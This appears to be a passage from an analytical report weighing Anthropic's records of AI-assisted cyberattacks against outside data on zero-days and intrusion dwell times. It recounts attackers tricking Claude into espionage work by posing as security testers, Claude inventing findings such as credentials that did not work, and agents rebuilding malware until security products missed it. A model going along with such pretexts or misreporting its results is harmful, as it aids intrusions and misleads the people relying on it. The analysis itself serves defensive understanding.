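Records of what attackers asked a company's AI model to do can be compared with the tests and estimates. Anthropic has published unusually detailed records of this kind and concludes that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest, or states from criminals. The records support this fairly well for building tools and running large operations, but they contain much less evidence that a low-skill attacker can stay unnoticed for months in a chosen, well-defended network, as an APT does.

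### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated detection and its own investigations. It banned other accounts that year, but the study included only those with enough detail to classify what the user had done.

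The researchers matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. ATT&CK sorts several hundred techniques under 14 broader aims, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. They recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 aims. The median account used 16 techniques.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

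| Part | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the user, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Claude itself graded technical sophistication, using the account's prompts and use of tools. Anthropic's automated classifiers and its investigators assessed the impact.

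Guru and colleagues added the parts instead of multiplying them so that one missing element would not cancel the rest. Someone who has built working malware but apparently not used it still gets a substantial score. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but the score does not estimate whether an attack would succeed, because in a real attack on a hardened target, good tools cannot make up for having no way in.

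### Skill and the risk score

Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation (the square of the correlation). The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with risk, or about 7% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

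Guru and colleagues infer that the attackers who gain the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. They may be right, but the score does not measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same attackers could have done without Claude. A skilled group might score highly for an operation it could have run anyway.

The published correlation may also understate how much skill matters, because Claude's grades contain errors. An expert who delegates everything in short, vague prompts could look like a novice, and a novice who pastes in someone else's code could look like an expert. To use invented figures, if half of the variation in the grades reflected real differences in skill, and 70% of the variation in the rest of the score reflected real differences in risk, a measured correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of about 0.47 (0.28/√(0.5 × 0.7)).

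The choice of accounts could also weaken the observed relationship between skill and danger. Experts who successfully hide what they are doing don't get banned, so they are missing from the data, and they may be both highly skilled and highly dangerous.

### What attackers wanted from the model

About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Preparing tools was also the most expensive phase in Google DeepMind's basket of attacks, so we would expect attackers to want help with it. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used a model to move through a network after breaking in. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and this technique predicted a high score better than any other.

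The 6.5% figure may be low because many users never broke into a network, because some preferred to do this step themselves, or because the models were too unreliable or refused to help. The study ended in March 2026, a month before AISI reported that a model had completed an attack on its simulated company network for the first time. The share could be considerably higher with newer models.

About 84% of the accounts sought help with evasion, mostly to hide malware from security programs or interfere with those programs. The highest- and lowest-risk users did this at about the same rate. Even a criminal who will soon announce the attack with a ransom demand needs malware that gets past automatic checks. A need for stealth therefore distinguishes an APT from a low-skill attacker only if testers specify who or what the attacker has to avoid, and for how long. These figures count what people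 tried to do with the model, not how well the results worked. Astra's score of 52% for evasion suggests that such help was still unreliable several months later.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues link the rise to more use of Claude inside live networks, including by people with low or moderate skill. But the median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the researchers say better detection may explain part of the change. Better models may also have contributed, because the risk score includes how much the model can add to the harm.

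A modest change in the typical score can also produce a rise like this. If the scores in each half of the year followed a bell curve of the same width, the average would have to rise by about 0.58 standard deviations to move the share above a fixed cut-off from 33% to 56%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, chosen here for illustration, that is about 6 points out of 100.

### Orchestration as a better sign of danger

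Anthropic concludes that orchestration now distinguishes attackers better than skill or the number of techniques they use. Orchestration means connecting a model to tools and arranging the work so that it can carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. The main evidence is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a state-sponsored group that received the maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more.

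This shows that counting techniques would have missed a very dangerous user. It is weaker evidence that orchestration is a good measure, because that conclusion depends heavily on one unusual case, ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, and the researchers did not publish a figure for how well it predicts risk across the 832 accounts.

Coordinating several AI models is also a skill, and the fastest competitors in hacking contests did this. If Claude's grades mostly reflected traditional hacking knowledge, they would not have measured this skill.

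### GTG-1002: what the model did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002 as a well-resourced Chinese group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and published its account in November.

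Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected login details, moved between systems, and sorted stolen data by likely intelligence value. It also kept records that let the operators resume an attack days later. The operators had persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences.

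The operators made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen login details inside a network, and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operators spent two to ten minutes on their part.

Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work but probably saved the operators a smaller share of their time. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Cutting human effort per operation to 10–20% of its former level would let the same team run five to ten times as many operations, and the actual increase was probably smaller.

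The campaign gives little sign that AI solved the problems that usually limit an APT. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Anthropic does not describe any of the vulnerabilities the group exploited as a zero-day. Evidence suggests that after some intrusions the group handed its access to other teams to continue the operation. AI seems mainly to have let the group attack more targets at once.

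This is still serious uplift for a state. The invented state operator in the opening example wanted one particular network, but an intelligence service may want to enter thirty, and a model that only matches its ordinary staff can help it do so. Tests of routine hacking skills are therefore relevant to APTs too, as Anthropic recognised when it included elite groups running more operations in parallel in its Claude 4 threat models.

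### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some thought Anthropic had overstated the incident, while others called the account "made up". In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers could get so much more from these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new.

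Later tests have weakened Tentler's objection. RAND's retest and AISI's ranges showed that agents can carry out long attacks with little help, although the tests used newer models and had no human defenders. The results make Anthropic's account more plausible but don't confirm what happened in this campaign. Beaumont's point is compatible with the account, since an APT can gain a lot by doing familiar things on a larger scale.

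Ars Technica also questioned the value of automation that succeeded against so few targets. A low success rate would be disappointing if human operators would have done better with the same amount of work, but nobody has made that comparison. As a hypothetical example, a team might normally break into two of five targets, while the same team with an AI system might break into four of thirty. Its success rate would fall by two-thirds, but the number of victims would double.

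The lack of technical evidence is a more serious problem. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces of attackers' tools and computers that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that Anthropic also gave no hint of how it had identified the attackers. Outsiders therefore had little way to check the 80–90% estimate or the link to China.

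### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes indicators of compromise for several of them, which partly answers the earlier criticism. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is responsible.

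One case involved a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic's identification is consistent with public reporting that links the activity to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Microsoft had already reported on one of the campaign's methods in July 2026, so some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic.

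The Russian-aligned group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The agents could keep trying because a security product gives a clear result, whereas human defenders may give no sign of what they have noticed. The case is good evidence that AI can help an APT avoid automatic detection, though Anthropic says only that such attackers can "in theory" outpace defenders.

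AI also helped the group keep access to compromised accounts, partly through scheduled jobs that ran without human involvement. None of the tests of Claude 4 or Astra measured this kind of persistence. But Anthropic gives no figures for how long the group stayed in its victims' networks or how much AI extended that time.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* refers to an exploit operation run by Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic identified only two of the several operators as undergraduates. Both were studying in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive operations job at another. They had few of a state's resources, as far as anyone knows, but they were not low-skill attackers, so the case is not an example of novices finding zero-days.

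One of this group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. Anthropic does not say how many were real, and AI models often report flaws that don't exist. The group separately found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. These confirmed flaws are stronger evidence that a small team with some training can use AI to get past one of an APT's bottlenecks.

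The criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. In one attack, one of them used a single login token stolen from a developer to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic thinks the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the AI.

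Most of these intrusions began with stolen login details, so the attackers did not need a zero-day. Some attackers were also careless about hiding, and one exposed their own server address and several access credentials. These attackers gained speed and scale, which is enough to cause enormous harm, but they did not work with the patience and secrecy of spies.

A lone French-speaking hacktivist comes closest to crossing the line between low-skill attackers and advanced persistent threats. The hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and used it successfully on at least four sites. The hacktivist also took steps to regain access after a clean-up.

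### Crossing the line or erasing it?

The table compares the cases by the three bottlenecks that matter most to an APT.

| Attacker | Zero-days | Stealth | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | None reported | No reported improvement | Access passed to other teams |
| Russian-aligned group | None reported | Rebuilt malware until products missed it | Partly automated |
| Group with two students | Several confirmed by the group, others possible | Looked for flaws in security products | No duration reported |
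| ShinyHunters affiliates | None reported | Mixed | Created new login details |
| Lone hacktivist | One | Used stolen AI accounts as cover | Prepared for clean-ups |

Anthropic claims that AI turns low-level hacktivists into APTs. The hacktivist it describes used a previously unknown flaw and prepared to keep access, which a low-skill attacker could hardly have done alone a few years ago. But political parties and think tanks are often much less well defended than ministries or intelligence services, and Anthropic does not show that the hacktivist went unnoticed for long or establish how much the person could do without AI.

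The cases show some small groups getting past individual bottlenecks, but they don't show that the gap between low-skill attackers and advanced persistent threats has closed. In none of them does an unskilled person choose a hardened network, break in and stay for months despite a competent security team. Anthropic has a stronger case on tools and labour. A few people can now build software, process stolen data and attack dozens of organisations at once, which used to require a much larger team.

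Anthropic adds that intent now distinguishes criminals from states better than sophistication does. Intent matters mainly because it determines the target. The ShinyHunters affiliates could exploit whichever companies their stolen login details gave them access to, whereas the Russian-aligned group worked hard to reach particular Ukrainian officials and drone makers. An attacker who needs access to a particular network still has to overcome its defences.

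It is also easier to make states hard to identify than to match what they can do. Suppose that states carry out 20% of a set of intrusions and use sophisticated tools in 80% of theirs, while other attackers use such tools in 5% of theirs. An investigator who finds sophisticated tools can then put the chance that a state was responsible at 80%:

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.80

If AI lets the other attackers use such tools in 40% of their intrusions, the chance falls to 33%. The tools would then be a poor clue to who is behind an intrusion, even though the other attackers may be no better at hiding or at breaking into hardened networks. Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that tools are becoming a poor clue much better than it supports the claim that anyone can operate like a state.

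The September cases also complicate Anthropic's earlier conclusion about orchestration. The company now treats autonomy and harm as separate, because humans directed every step of several of the most serious compromises. Letting a model run attacks alone reduces their cost and allows more of them, but an expert who supervises each step can still do more damage to one important victim.

### One company's view

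Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not what they do by hand or with other models, including open-weight ones. It often cannot see whether malware written with Claude's help was ever used. Anthropic chose the most notable cases for its September report and says they are not typical, so they show what some attackers can do but not how many can do it.

The cases may make states and criminals look more alike than they are. An intelligence service worried about discovery has good reason to run a private model, and one that uses Claude carefully may never get caught. The state operators Anthropic finds are therefore likely to be the less careful ones, or those running less sensitive operations, and they may resemble criminals more than an average APT does.

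Attackers also used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in these cyber operations, not its more powerful Fable or Mythos models. The harm to poorly defended companies therefore did not depend on the models with the highest test scores. Some criminals still tried to get better models. A Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

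Anthropic has commercial reasons to present its models as powerful and its safeguards as effective. Its records are still useful, and nobody else could have published them, but its commercial interest makes independent evidence more valuable. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* is only a partial check because it includes some of the results from the 832 accounts. Google's zero-day count and investigations by its security firm, Mandiant, draw on different data, though Google also sells AI models.

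### Who uses zero-days

Google's threat researchers counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts a flaw only if attackers used it before a fix was publicly available. Google linked 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. The table combines Google's figure for criminals with the counts reported by SecurityWeek, and includes likely attributions.

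| Attacker | Zero-days | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 | 21% |

Spyware companies and some criminals therefore had zero-days in 2025, as well as states. A government agency without skilled researchers could buy access to them from a spyware company, so money could replace technical ability even without AI. Financially motivated attackers used almost twice as many zero-days as the five recorded in 2024, but fewer than the ten in 2023, so these counts do not show a clear upward trend.

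The criminals who used zero-days were not necessarily low-skill attackers. Charrier and colleagues link one established group, or people associated with it, to zero-days in four of the past five years. Such groups belong in the middle of the NCSC's range of attackers, alongside companies that sell intrusion services. The figures weaken the assumption that using a zero-day indicates a state attacker, but they don't show that novices could find or use zero-days.

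If the Chinese-speaking group found a dozen zero-days a month, which nobody has publicly confirmed, that would be 144 a year, more than the 90 Google counted in use worldwide in 2025. But attackers may never use many of the flaws they find, and Google's count includes only exploitation that somebody detected and disclosed. Google could not attribute 48 of the 90 flaws, and careful states are probably among the attackers its count misses most often.

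### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. The median time before a victim learned of an intrusion was 14 days across all cases and 122 days in espionage cases. Intrusions that used one particular stealthy backdoor, a tool for getting back into a network, lasted 393 days on average. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, sees a clear divergence between criminals, who seek immediate effect, and sophisticated espionage groups, which seek extreme persistence.

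Time to detection reflects attackers' goals as well as their skill. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers, who have to make contact to demand a ransom. A criminal group might have been able to hide for months but had no reason to. North Korean workers who took jobs at foreign companies under false identities also went undetected for a median of 122 days, so a long stay does not always require advanced hacking. The figures exclude undiscovered intrusions, which may be the longest.

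Tests still differ greatly from real espionage. GPT-6 Astra's median run in AISI's Zero Energy range lasted 42.6 hours, about 1.5% of 122 days, and nobody was trying to detect it. Espionage groups also hide in network equipment that often cannot run standard security software. Testing whether malware gets past such software would not show whether a model can choose a good place to hide or recognise when defenders are close to finding it.

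Mandiant found that attackers were using AI to work faster, especially in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. But it did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and it attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. Mandiant's findings and Anthropic's records can both be right, because Mandiant investigates victims' networks, where AI use may leave no trace, while Anthropic sees the AI use but often not the result. Mandiant's cases also all date from 2025, before the release of the models that did well in AISI's tests.

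Incident data from 2026 could better test Anthropic's claim. Faster thefts by criminals, or more attacks per group, would confirm the uplift already visible in Anthropic's cases. To show that low-skill attackers had become more like APTs, the data would have to include long, stealthy intrusions into well-defended networks by people with no state support and little previous skill.
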